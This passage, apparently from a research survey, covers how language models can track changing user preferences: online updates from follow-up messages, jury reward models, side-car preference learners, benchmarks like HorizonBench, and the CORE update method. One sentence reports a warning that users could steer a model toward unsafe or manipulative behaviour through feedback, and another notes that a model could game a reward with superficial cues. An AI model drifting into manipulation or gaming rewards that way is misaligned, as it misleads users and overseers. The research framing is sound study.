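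Discounting older answers requires data collected at different times, but Keswani and colleagues point out that many applications of AI to moral decisions rely on a static snapshot of people's preferences. With a snapshot, only the noise correction is possible.

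## Updating a trained model when preferences change

A model's preferences are fixed once training ends, while its users' preferences keep changing. The developer can collect new comparisons and train again, but this is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for smaller updates. These can change the language model's own weights, the few weights that describe a user over a fixed reward basis, or a small preference learner that runs alongside a frozen language model.

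| Place of the update | Trigger | Cost | What the system forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The user's next message, or a batch of interactions | A training step or a new adapter, and separate weights for each user | Behaviour that new feedback contradicts |
| User weights over a fixed basis | A new round of preference comparisons | A few answers per person and a small regression | People who answered before a cut-off date |
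| A separate preference learner | Each choice or rating | Extra computation for each answer | Nothing, unless the designer builds in forgetting |

### Turning a follow-up message into training

People rarely fill in preference comparisons while they use a chatbot, but they often react to its answers. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use these reactions to train the model. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they asked for YES or NO only. Training then takes four steps:

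1. The system records the answer and the probability that the model gave each token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. It adds the objection to the original prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer.
3. With the objection in view, the model recalculates the probability of each token in its old answer. It doesn't write a new one.
4. A training step makes a token more likely if its probability rose in hindsight, and less likely if it fell.

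The size of each adjustment depends on the token's advantage:

$$A_i = \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave token $i$ when it wrote the answer, and $q_i$ is the probability it gives the same token when the follow-up message is included in its context. Suppose the model originally gave the comma after YES a probability of 50%, and the user's objection lowers this to 5%. The comma's advantage is $\ln 0.1$, or about −2.3, so training makes it much less likely. If the probability of YES rises from 60% to 66%, its advantage is only about 0.1. A preference comparison would show only that the user preferred another answer, whereas this method identifies the part the user disliked.

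When a user asks for a more formal version of an email, the large negative advantages fall on words such as "Hey" and "Just". If the next message is unrelated, the advantages are close to zero and the model barely changes. A user who gives up and leaves sends no message, so their dissatisfaction has no effect.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that the method implicitly maximizes the user's reward. For an idealized user and model, they show that the advantage of a whole answer equals the user's reward for it minus a normalizing term. But that term depends on the answer, so it doesn't cancel when we compare two answers. If the reward for an answer doesn't depend on what the user says next, the term equals the reward, so the advantage is zero however much the user liked the answer. The experiments are better evidence for the method than this argument is.

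### Reversing a preference after 250 interactions

In the main personalization test, Qwen3-4B summarized Reddit posts for a simulated user who wanted concise, casual, beginner-friendly summaries. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, both simulated the user and judged the results on 256 new prompts. The trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. Each update used 16 interactions, so these results took about three and twelve updates, respectively.

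The researchers then repeated the test but reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional. The model quickly reversed what it had learned and settled on the new preference. It needed no dates or discount factor because each update uses only the latest reactions. Pooled training on the same record would have kept favouring the old preference until 250 interactions under the new one had balanced it.

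The conditions were favourable because the simulated user commented on the style of every answer and its preferences changed completely and suddenly. *SPRInG* (2026), which proposes another way to update a user's weights, describes real preferences as drifting gradually amid noise. The judge ignored factual accuracy, so a win doesn't show that the summaries were still correct. A model without this training did about as well as the trained one when it had the user's preferences in its prompt. If a user can state a preference in a sentence, editing the preference description takes less computation than retraining and is easier to undo.

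In a separate experiment, the researchers introduced three preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each. The profiles they describe include disliking emojis, disliking filler praise, and wanting direct answers with little formatting. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user and the judge because smaller models were too unreliable. The model being trained kept following the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones. But these preferences all call for plainer answers, so learning one may help with the others. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a user reverses one preference and keeps the rest.

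Xie and colleagues tested changing preferences with WASP, which generates a new low-rank adapter from each batch of a user's interactions. They used a film database to create synthetic users who liked or disliked four genres. A second batch of ratings reversed some of these tastes, confirmed others and did not cover the rest.

| Method | Accuracy on reversed tastes | Accuracy on unmentioned tastes |
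|---|---|---|
| WASP | 100% | 99.7% |
| New adapter trained on the full history | 51.4% | 64.7% |

For each preference that reversed, the adapter trained on the full history had two films reflecting the old preference and two reflecting the new one, so it did little better than guessing. WASP had an advantage because it was trained on 96,000 episodes of the same kind, from which it learned that the latest ratings override earlier ones. People seldom express their preferences in real conversations as clearly as in these ratings.

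WASP does not train on the individual user, so an update took only 62 to 162 milliseconds. Each user needed 8.7 MB of storage. Waiting for enough surprising interactions before updating cut the number of updates by about half, with almost no loss in text quality. The developer must train the 836-million-parameter network that writes the adapters in advance.

Learning from every reaction also creates a safety problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could gradually steer a model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour, and that their method cannot by itself tell harmful feedback from harmless. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that the model reads in hindsight, but they don't test this.

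### Updating a jury over a fixed basis

In Freedman's Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment (APA), a jury of personal reward models votes on candidate answers, and the developer can update the jury as the population changes. New annotators answer a selection of the original comparison questions. The developer fits each new annotator's weights by logistic regression and adds the resulting reward model to the pool of jurors, leaving the basis and the language model unchanged.

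One way to keep the jury current is to include everyone recruited in the last $\omega$ time steps and drop everyone else. Freedman proves a bound on how far this sliding-window jury can be from the current population:

$$\text{distance} \le \text{estimation error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

Each person's preferences are a direction in the space of basis weights. The distance between the jury and the population is the smallest average amount the jurors' directions would have to move to match the population's. Estimation error comes from fitting a juror's weights to a few answers, and sampling error comes from using a limited number of jurors. The last term measures how out of date the jury is. If the population moves by at most $\delta$ per step, it can have moved by up to $j\delta$ since the developer recruited a juror $j$ steps ago, and the average juror joined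 $(\omega-1)/2$ steps ago.

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.02 per month. The last term is then at most 0.11 for a twelve-month window and 0.02 for a three-month window. The longer window has four times as many jurors, but at the rate Freedman expects with six basis functions, this reduces the sampling error by only about a quarter. Recruiting more people at each step would reduce the sampling error without lengthening the window. The developer still has to guess $\delta$, and a small distance doesn't guarantee the right answer, because a few jurors can change the result of a close vote.

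### A jury from three centuries

Freedman tested APA on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. The basis consisted of six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. She set each century's weights by hand. In the sixteenth-century population, 75% were traditionalists who valued authority and purity and opposed equality. The twentieth-century population was evenly split between traditionalists and liberals. In the twenty-first-century population, 70% were progressives with roughly the opposite priorities to the traditionalists.

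Each simulated person made 20 comparisons. The fitted reward models then ranked pairs of new answers in the same order as the person's true rewards 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the century. Juries of 30 voted on three questions, each with ten candidate answers written by a language model. The next table shows the most frequent winners when a third of the jurors came from each century.

| Question | Plurality and instant-runoff voting | Borda count and Copeland's method |
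|---|---|---|
| Should women have the same rights as men? | No, because heaven set men above women | Women have earned the vote, and Parliament should extend it gradually |
| Should the husband head the household? | Yes, as a king governs his realm | Yes, because he provides for it, but he should listen |
| Should the state try and punish witches? | Yes | Yes |

Plurality picks the answer with the most first choices, and instant-runoff voting also starts from first choices, so both can favour a group that agrees on its favourite. Borda count and Copeland's method, which picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head votes, use the whole ranking, so they can favour a compromise. When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules produced the same winner in seven of nine cases. The experiment shows that the voting rule can matter a great deal when a jury is divided. It provides little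 evidence about history because, as Freedman acknowledges, the winners in the single-century juries largely follow from the weights she chose.

The basis also cannot represent the fact that most people had stopped believing in witches by the twentieth century. Each reward model adds up how well an answer fits six moral concerns, and punishing witches fits five of them, so even the all-twentieth-century jury voted for punishment most often.

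### Why new weights can't add a missing value

A reward basis can't represent a taste that none of its functions measures, as with the user who always picked the funny response. Fitting new weights over a frozen basis doesn't help. Suppose that people start to care about privacy, which is not part of the basis, and that two answers, A and B, have the same basis scores $\phi$ although only A protects the user's privacy. Choosing A over B leaves the user's weights unchanged, because the gradient for that comparison is

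$$-\sigma(-h)\,\big(\phi(A)-\phi(B)\big) = 0,$$

where $h$ is the predicted reward gap between the two answers.

If the basis scores do differ, the regression may infer a preference the person doesn't have. For example, if calibration answers that protect privacy also tend to defy authority, someone who cares only about privacy will get a negative weight on authority. Their reward model may predict their choices on these questions well, but on unrelated questions it will give lower scores to answers that respect authority, even though the person doesn't care about authority.

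Freedman's bound doesn't cover this error. It defines a person's true preferences as the closest match that the fixed basis allows, so all three terms could be zero even if privacy has no effect on the jury's decisions. A developer can check for the problem by repeating some questions to new annotators. If their answers are consistent but their fitted reward models predict those answers poorly, the basis is probably missing something. The developer then has to learn a new basis, which is the resource-intensive step that APA is meant to avoid.

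Results from real people raise a more basic doubt about updating individual weights. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. The personal part made no reliable difference to accuracy on either PRISM or Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries.

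The researchers also tried adding new users, as APA does. Using Community Alignment, they learned a basis from 140 people, froze it and fitted personal weights for 60 others. With 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons per person, the personal weights never predicted choices better than the shared weights alone, and with five they were 1.2 percentage points worse. The shared weights predicted these new users' choices 2.9 points better than the original reward model.

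The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Real differences between people may be weaker, or the reward model's representation of the responses may not capture them. Eldagla, Freedman and colleagues also report that a preprocessing bug affected the published accuracy figures for LoRe, which APA builds on. Their closest replication of LoRe did worse than the original reward model.

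This is a serious problem for personal reward models fitted to only a few answers. It is less serious for tracking a population, because a developer could fit one set of weights to everyone in a new cohort. Doing so would use far more comparisons than any one person provides, but would lose the disagreements that the jury is supposed to represent.

### Learning beside an unchanged model

A preference learner that runs alongside the language model avoids changing its weights. In *T-POP* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues train a small neural network to estimate how much a user will like a piece of text. As the language model writes, the system considers its most likely next tokens and scores each one:

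$$\text{score}(v) = \pi(v \mid y_{<p}) + \omega\, r\big([y_{<p}, v]\big)$$

Here $y_{<p}$ is the text so far, $\pi$ is the unchanged model's probability for token $v$, and $r$ is the small network's reward for the text with $v$ added. The constant $\omega$, unrelated to the window length above, sets the strength of personalization.

T-POP writes two answers at the same time. For one, it always picks the token with the highest score. For the other, it adds a bonus to the scores of tokens whose effect on the reward is uncertain, so that the user's choice between the answers is more informative. After each choice, T-POP retrains the small network on all the user's choices so far.

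GPT-4o simulated users who wanted creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers. In the tests that tracked progress, scores from a separate reward model rose sharply in the first 20 interactions and peaked after 40 to 60. For a user who wanted concise answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose from 0.39 to 0.56 after five choices and 0.63 after ten. But each query took about 23 seconds, twice as long as with AMULET, the strongest competing method, even with answers limited to 128 tokens.

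Much of the improvement probably comes from something other than learning the user's preference. With clean choices, the final score was 0.656, compared with 0.451 for an untrained network. When the researchers reversed 49 of 100 choices, the score was still 0.610. Choices this noisy carry almost no information about what the user wants, yet more than three quarters of the gain over the untrained network remained.

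T-POP gives every choice the same weight however old it is, which amounts to pooled training for a single user. Qu and colleagues leave long-term changes in preference to future work, but one of their noise tests suggests how T-POP would handle them. They reversed about 60% of the choices in the last third of the interactions, and the final score was the same as with clean data. They treat this as a strength, but if the user had really changed their mind, the same result would mean that T-POP had not adapted.

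PEARL, the selective-forgetting method of Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, does respond to such changes. It keeps a matrix, $A^{-1}$, of its uncertainty about different features of users and answers. Each rating reduces the uncertainty about the features involved. If the prediction was unusually far off, PEARL adds some of the uncertainty back:

$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\,(r-\hat r)^2\, g g^\top$$

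The vector $g$ represents the features of this user and answer, $r-\hat r$ is the prediction error, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the system reacts. Suppose a user who preferred short, formal answers now wants long, formal ones. The errors occur along the direction for length, so PEARL's uncertainty about length rises and it tries longer answers, while its uncertainty about formality stays low. A cap keeps the uncertainty from rising above its level before the system had any data.

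PEARL's network has about 100,000 parameters and runs in milliseconds on an ordinary processor. In the experiments, a preference learner that was never updated did worse than random selection after the researchers inverted some users' ratings. The answers it selected had an average rating of 0.480, compared with 0.537 for random selection.

*HyperTrace* (2026) needs no training. It keeps plain-language hypotheses about the user's preferences and revises its confidence in them as the user makes choices. People can read these hypotheses, so a mistaken update is easier to spot than it would be in a network's weights. Like T-POP, it requires users to compare answers explicitly.

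### Following a person or replacing a cohort

The methods also differ in whose preferences they update. Freedman's model of change is designed not to distinguish between people changing their minds and people being replaced by newcomers, which makes sense when one set of rules has to serve the whole population.

APA replaces jurors but doesn't update their views. A juror who changes their mind the day after joining still counts as a vote for their old view until the window moves past them. The jury also represents only the people who join it. If 5% of the population holds a view, a random jury of 30 has a 21% chance of including nobody who holds it.

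A personal assistant needs new evidence from the same person, because data from a new cohort can't show whether this user has changed. *PREFER* (2026), which personalizes summaries of product reviews, updates one user's weights over a fixed set of aspects. When a simulated user's interest gradually moved from one aspect to another, the estimated weights followed with a lag. A system that shows people only what they used to like gets few chances to learn that they now like something else, and a version of PREFER that chose some of its content at random recovered better than one that didn't.

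### Which results involve real people

| Work | Whose preferences | How they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, reversal test | A user played by a language model | The researchers reversed them |
| Xie and colleagues, film test | Synthetic users | The researchers reversed some of them |
| Freedman | Simulated people from three centuries | She specified each century's values |
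| Eldagla and colleagues, PRISM and Community Alignment | Real people | The study didn't examine change |
| Qu and colleagues | Users played by GPT-4o | They stayed the same |
| Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, PRISM | Real people | The researchers inverted their ratings |

None of these studies follows real people's choices between answers as their preferences change. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 real conversations from WildChat, which made most of their models better at following instructions. But they pooled the conversations to improve a shared model rather than tracking individual users. They also selected conversations with signs of feedback, which make up only about 3% of WildChat, so a real user might need many more than 50 interactions to teach a model their preferences.

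The closest evidence of real change comes from Xie and colleagues' analysis of dated product reviews and research abstracts. Texts by the same person were less alike the further apart they were written. A person's most recent texts were also the most useful for predicting their next ones, and for abstracts, using the oldest texts was slightly worse than using no history. These results support giving recent evidence more weight, but they concern what people write rather than which answers they prefer. A researcher who moves to a new subject will write different abstracts but may still want the same kind of answers from a chatbot.

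## Responding to a user whose preference may have changed

However a system stores a user's preferences, it has to decide how to use them in its next answer. In an example from Dey and colleagues, a user tells an assistant that she prefers savoury food. She later mentions that she has been exploring the local bakeries, and later still that she has come to enjoy something sweet. Suppose she also asks each time where to get a snack. An assistant that always recommends a savoury place has remembered what she said, but its third answer is wrong.

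### Remembering a preference and misusing it

For *HorizonBench*, Li and colleagues generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users and wrote 4,245 multiple-choice questions about them. When a preference changes, the user mentions a life event but doesn't state the new preference. For example, one user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then wants direct advice. In questions about a changed preference, one of the four wrong answers fits the old preference.

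Across 25 models, an average of 29% of mistakes were the outdated answer, consistently but only modestly above the 25% expected if mistakes fell evenly on the four wrong answers. In a follow-up on 200 questions, two of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, read only the relevant conversations and scored 27% and 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. The models could use the new preference when it was stated, but they often failed to infer it. People found the inference easier. In a check on 60 questions, the majority of three annotators identified the intended new preference 87% of the time.

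Better search doesn't solve this problem, because users talking about a new job don't mention how they like to discuss philosophy. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, less often than a random selection of the same size would have (22.1%).

Memory can also lead an assistant to bring up preferences that have nothing to do with the question. *OP-Bench* (2026) scores assistants on how well they avoid this. On questions unrelated to anything in memory, GPT-4o-mini scored almost 100 without a memory system and between 38 and 78 with three different ones. The more sophisticated memory systems tended to do worse.

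### Three states and five strategies

Dey and colleagues use three states to describe how far an assistant can rely on a preference. A preference is established if the user has stated it clearly and nothing contradicts it, uncertain if the evidence is weak or ambiguous, and revised if newer evidence has superseded it. The user's preference for savoury food starts out established, becomes uncertain when she mentions the bakeries, and is revised once she says she enjoys something sweet.

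They also distinguish five strategies for replying.

| Strategy | What the assistant does | Reply to the request for a snack |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the preference | Uses it without checking | Recommends a cheese pastry |
| Ask | Asks an open question to fill a gap | Asks what she feels like eating |
| Confirm | Checks whether the preference still holds | Asks whether she still prefers savoury food |
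| Hedge | Offers options without committing to one | Suggests a sandwich shop and a cake shop |
| Change course | Drops the old preference and says so | Notes that her taste seems to have changed and starts afresh |

In their benchmark, a preference is labeled "revised" when the old one is wrong and the user hasn't yet stated the new one. Once she states it, the preference becomes "established" again. The assistant may therefore not know what a "revised" preference has changed to. In one sample dialogue, a user who normally books three-star hotels says she might spend more on a reunion but hasn't decided. By the next session the label is "revised", although she has only asked for a planning checklist. To the assistant, her preference still looks uncertain, so it is still sensible to ask her about it.

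### What people preferred

To find out which strategies suit each state, Dey and colleagues showed annotators 500 dialogues in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Indonesian. Three annotators read each dialogue and chose the reply they preferred from several that used different strategies.

| State | Act on the preference | Ask | Confirm | Hedge | Change course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
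| Uncertain | 8.5% | 27.0% | 28.4% | 26.6% | 9.5% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 20.0% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 26.2% |

The researchers then tried all 15 ways of dividing the five strategies into a preferred group and a rejected one, and kept the division that best fitted the choices in each state. When the preference is established, acting on it is the only suitable strategy. When it is uncertain, asking, confirming and hedging are suitable. When it is revised, every strategy is suitable except acting on the old preference.

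These percentages pool all the annotators, so they have the same ambiguity as the 70/30 count at the start. The nearly even split in the uncertain state could mean that each annotator likes all three strategies about equally, or that some always want a question and others always want options. The annotators were also judging written dialogues about somebody else's preferences and didn't have to answer the assistant's questions themselves, so they probably underestimated the effort of answering.

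Other work suggests that the wish to be asked is itself a personal preference. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports interviews with users of AI companions. None argued against being asked before the companion used a memory, but the paper cautions that this doesn't establish a shared wish for confirmation every time. Li, Chen and colleagues point out in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) that someone may let an assistant act alone at work but want to approve messages to family. The same person may also start demanding confirmation after the assistant sends something too early.

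One study tested whether assistants could learn preferences from four simulated users, modelled on characters from two television comedies, over 99 sessions each. Assistants with memory systems that retrieve past records chose no better than an assistant without memory. Assistants that kept notes in files chose better, but then applied preferences in the wrong contexts. Even when the correct preference was available, the model's default behavior was hard to override.

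### Recognizing a suitable reply and writing one

The benchmark by Dey and colleagues has 250 simulated people, 50 for each of five languages, and about 25,000 user messages that call for a reply. Each person talks to an assistant over 10 to 14 sessions, and most have preferences that change at planned points. The researchers tested eight models. In one test, the model picked from four replies, two of which used a suitable strategy. In the other, it wrote its own reply, and a panel of language models identified the reply's main strategy.

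The last column below comes from a further test, in which the researchers told the model which strategy to use.

| State | Picked a suitable reply | Wrote one unaided | Wrote one when told the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.3% | 83.1% | 96.4% |
| Uncertain | 82.4% | 36.9% | 93.1% |
| Revised | 83.5% | 47.9% | 94.0% |

Models recognized suitable replies far more often than they wrote them. Their most common mistake was to act on the old preference, which was the main strategy in 59% of replies when the preference was uncertain and 52% when it was revised. The best model, GPT-5.4, wrote suitable replies in 62% of uncertain cases and 68% of revised ones, while the weakest, Qwen3-8B, did so in 22% and 24%.

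The gap between picking a suitable reply and writing one is somewhat smaller than it looks, because a model that picks at random is right half the time. If models guess whenever they don't recognize a suitable reply, a score of 82% means that they recognize one about 65% of the time. That still leaves a gap of 28 points in the uncertain state and 19 in the revised state. The gap also depends on the scoring rule, because many replies act on the preference and then add a question. If a reply counts as suitable when any part of it is, the share of suitable replies rises to 48% for uncertain preferences and 55% for revised ones.

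When models were told which strategy to use, they followed the instruction about 95% of the time, and the quality of their replies was almost the same in all three states. This is the best evidence that models struggle with choosing a strategy rather than carrying it out. But a suitable strategy doesn't guarantee that the user will accept the reply. In the uncertain state, the instruction raised the share of suitable replies by 56 points, while the share of replies that the simulated user accepted rose only from 44% to 59%.

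Dey and colleagues also examined the internal activity of four open models. From this activity, a simple classifier called a probe could identify the state of the preference with 80.5% accuracy and the upcoming strategy with 70%, compared with 33% and 20% for guessing. Yet removing or amplifying the signal for the state changed the share of suitable replies by at most about one percentage point. The models appear to contain information about the state without using it to choose a strategy, although the researchers may have missed another way it has an effect.

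### Why better prompts didn't help much

The researchers tried five inexpensive remedies. The table shows how each changed the share of suitable replies, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the five strategies | −0.8 | +3.0 | +3.5 |
| Supply the true state of each preference | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | −1.5 | +2.7 | +3.4 |
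| Show worked examples | −3.4 | +3.5 | +4.7 |
| Write five replies and keep the best | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 |

Explanations, reasoning and examples made models hedge more, both when hedging was appropriate and when the user's preference was settled. Giving models the true state of the preference made almost no difference, which fits the finding that they already have some of this information but don't use it.

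The improvement in the last row is surprisingly small. If each reply to an uncertain preference had an independent 37% chance of using a suitable strategy, a set of five would contain at least one such reply 90% of the time. So small an improvement suggests that a model uses nearly the same strategy each time it answers a given message.

Telling a model that a preference is uncertain therefore does little, while telling it to confirm the preference works very well. A developer could have a separate component choose the strategy and instruct the model to follow it. Dey and colleagues didn't test this, and instead trained the model to choose the strategy itself.

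### Training the choice of strategy

They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several replies to the same message and training favours those that score above the group's average. The main reward is the average of three scores: whether the strategy suits the state (SC), whether a simulated user accepts the reply (UA), and the quality of the reply (R), rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A model could earn this reward by learning superficial cues that happen to go with the right strategy in the training dialogues. The researchers therefore added a second term, called Link:

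$$r = \tfrac{1}{3}(\text{SC} + \text{UA} + \text{R}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\text{Pref}(s)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal activity as it writes the first eight tokens, and $P$ is a probe's estimate of which strategy the model is using. $\text{Pref}(s)$ is the set of percentages that annotators gave the five strategies in state $s$. The KL term is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The researchers retrained the probe every ten steps to keep up with changes in the model.

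Suppose the preference for savoury food is uncertain. If the probe assigns 80% probability to the model acting on the preference and 5% to each alternative, the KL term is 1.51. If it assigns 80% to confirming the preference instead, the term is 0.60. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, favouring confirmation earns 0.09 more reward, in addition to the third of a point for choosing a suitable strategy. The term reaches zero only when the probe's estimate matches the annotators' mixture. The method therefore personalizes what the assistant recommends but trains its conversational style on everyone's pooled choices.

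A variant, Link+CF, also shifts the model's internal activity towards a different state and rewards the model if its strategy moves towards what annotators preferred for that state. The table shows the average share of suitable replies for the four open models. The models that wrote the training dialogues also wrote the test dialogues in the middle column.

| Training | Dialogues like those in training | Benchmark dialogues | Gap |
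|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 48.0% | 2.5 |
| GRPO | 67.0% | 55.5% | 11.5 |
| GRPO with Link | 72.0% | 65.5% | 6.5 |
| GRPO with Link+CF | 73.0% | 66.5% | 6.5 |

SFT reached 62% and DPO 63% on dialogues like those in training. On the benchmark, GRPO beat both for nearly every model. Adding Link to GRPO improved all four models on the benchmark and nearly halved the gap. It also raised the share of replies that simulated users accepted from 43.5% to 48%.

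Neither set of test dialogues shares any personas with the training data, although Dey and colleagues describe the gap as a drop on unfamiliar personas. The sets differ in which models wrote them, since open models produced the training dialogues while Claude and Gemini models produced the benchmark. The smaller gap is therefore better evidence that the skill transfers to a different style of conversation than that it transfers to new personas.

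The results show less clearly how well the trained models distinguish the three states. The benchmark scores weight the states equally, and hedging is suitable in two of them, so a model that always hedged would score 67%. The best training method reached 66.5%. Replies also improved in quality and acceptance, so the models probably learned more than to always hedge. Separate results for established preferences would settle this by showing whether the trained models had started to check preferences that users had already made clear.

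### Deciding whether to update the record

An assistant that replies well to the remark about bakeries still has to decide whether to change what it has stored. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this decision. The paper uses the term "persona drift" for a model gradually departing from what the user really wants, for example by giving too much weight to passing remarks.

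Their method, CORE, keeps a probability for each possible value of a preference, such as savoury or sweet. After each message, it estimates which value the message supports and whether the evidence is relevant, ambiguous or in conflict with the current record. It then takes one of three actions:

- It commits the evidence to the record if the message clearly expresses a lasting preference, as when the user says that she now prefers sweet things.
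- It defers if the message is relevant but unresolved, like the remark about bakeries.
- It ignores the evidence if the message is irrelevant or concerns only the present occasion, such as a request for a cake for a colleague's birthday.

Only a commitment changes the stored probabilities $b$:

$$b_t(v) \propto b_{t-1}(v)\,e^{g\,\Delta(v)}$$

$\Delta(v)$ measures how strongly the message supports value $v$, and $g$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the update. Suppose the record gives savoury food 80% and sweet food 20%, and $\Delta$ is 2 points higher for sweet than for savoury. The probability of sweet rises to 65% if $g$ is 1, but only to 40% if $g$ is 0.5, so savoury remains more likely in the second case. A separate step determines whether the model answers or asks for clarification.

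A system that committed every remark would be easy to mislead. Starting from the same 80%, five weak hints worth 0.3 points each would make sweet the more likely value, even if the user's taste had never changed.

Zhang and colleagues trained CORE on a small Llama model and tested it on simulated dialogues in a benchmark called PERSIST. Each dialogue establishes preferences, adds ambiguous remarks, then applies pressure such as an appeal to authority or a false sense of urgency. CORE's replies followed the established preference 80.8% of the time under pressure, compared with 71.9% for the strongest competing method. When the researchers removed the three actions, the share of unsupported changes to the record rose from 11.3% to 22.9%. Human evaluators compared 96 pairs of conversations and preferred CORE in 62 and its competitor in 22.

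PERSIST mostly penalizes giving up a preference too easily, so a system that rarely updates preferences could score well on it. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested real reversals separately. When a user clearly announced a lasting change, CORE immediately rated the new value most likely, with a probability of 58% that later rose to 82%. When the user was tentative at first, CORE did not switch until the user confirmed the change. Retraining on every reaction also let a model follow a simulated user's reversal, but it is less selective.

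A change is harder to handle when the user never announces it. CORE doesn't store deferred evidence separately, so a series of small hints may never lead to an update. The researchers acknowledge that it may adapt slowly when people express a change weakly. The chief executive in *HorizonBench* is an extreme example, because the news of her promotion doesn't mention discussion style. Inferring a preference description from her past choices would have the same weakness until she had made enough new choices.

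*Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant with a stricter rule, under which only an explicit correction can replace a saved preference. If a user who normally spends forty dollars says "only sixty tonight", the assistant applies the new limit to that evening's task and keeps the usual one on file. Users can easily predict what such an assistant will remember, but they have to report every change themselves.

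### How far to trust simulated users

Dey et al. and Zhang et al. both rely heavily on users played or written by language models. This lets them know exactly when a preference changed, which they can't tell from real conversations. But simulated users may not signal a change the way people do.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators carry out the same customer-service tasks with the same assistant. The simulators tended to be more polite than the people and to give more information at once. Most general-purpose simulators also inflated the assistant's success rate, which was 63.6% with people and as high as 77.8% with simulators.

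How user simulators express doubt matters most here, because doubt is often the sign that a preference is uncertain. People expressed uncertainty in 7.3% of their messages, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 3.0% for UserLM-8B, a model built to imitate users. An assistant trained with either simulator could learn the wrong threshold for asking a question.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that user simulators were least reliable as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Switching simulators alone changed an assistant's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

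Simulations can still help compare assistants. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), ratings from simulators that had profiles of real users correlated at about 0.7 with human judgments on maths tutoring and document writing. That may be enough to identify a large improvement, but confirming a difference of a few points between two training methods requires a test with people.

Training an assistant with a simulator is riskier than testing with one, because the assistant can adapt to the simulator's quirks. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a role-playing language model beat the original only 51% of the time, no better than chance, while the copy trained with a simulator that had learned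 from real users' messages won 58% of the time. Giving the role-playing model varied personalities helped on an automatic benchmark but didn't close the gap.

Dey and colleagues used simulated users that role-play personalities, and they rewarded the models they trained partly for replies the simulated user accepted. They didn't test the trained models with real people. A convincing trial would use participants' own preferences as they changed over several weeks, so that the participants would benefit from well-timed questions and have to put up with unnecessary ones.

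## Comparing accuracy and fairness across methods

Even a trial with real participants would need a fair way to score the methods. Most studies report a reward model's average accuracy over all users, which can be high even if the model predicts some users' preferences poorly.

### Four measures

Suppose users fall into groups, where group $g$ makes up a share $s_g$ of users and the model predicts its choices with accuracy $a_g$. A group can also be a single user. Three measures follow:

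$$\text{average} = \sum_g s_g a_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g a_g, \qquad \text{gap} = \max_g a_g - \min_g a_g$$

The fourth is accuracy after a change, which counts only the choices people made after their preferences changed.

Suppose a new method raises accuracy from 80% to 84% for nine users in ten and lowers it from 70% to 55% for the rest. Average accuracy rises from 79% to 81%, but worst-group accuracy falls by 15 points, and the gap between the two groups grows from 10 points to 29.

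Each measure can be misleading on its own. A model that guesses at random for everyone has no accuracy gap. A model that follows every new answer does well when someone's preferences really change, but it also follows careless answers from people whose preferences haven't changed.

### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of personalization methods on common data. Besides a pooled reward model, a separate model per user and variational preference learning (VPL), they tested four other ways of using a person's identity or past choices:

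- Retrieval puts the user's three most relevant past choices in the prompt of an ordinary language model.
- The ID method adds the user's identifier to the prompt of a pooled reward model.
- Group preference optimization (GPO) trains an extra network to predict a person's choices from a few examples.
- The shared model learns a list of numbers for each user and reads it along with the prompt.

The shared model's loss combines two predictions of each choice, one made with the user's own code $u$ and one with a generic code $u_0$:

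$$\alpha\,\ell(x,y_w,y_l,u) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(x,y_w,y_l,u_0)$$

The second term teaches the model what users have in common. The next table shows average accuracy at the largest training set size used for each dataset. The first row shows a general reward model with no further training.

| Method | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Retrieval | 51% | 49% | 48% |
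| Pooled model | 74% | 64% | 49% |
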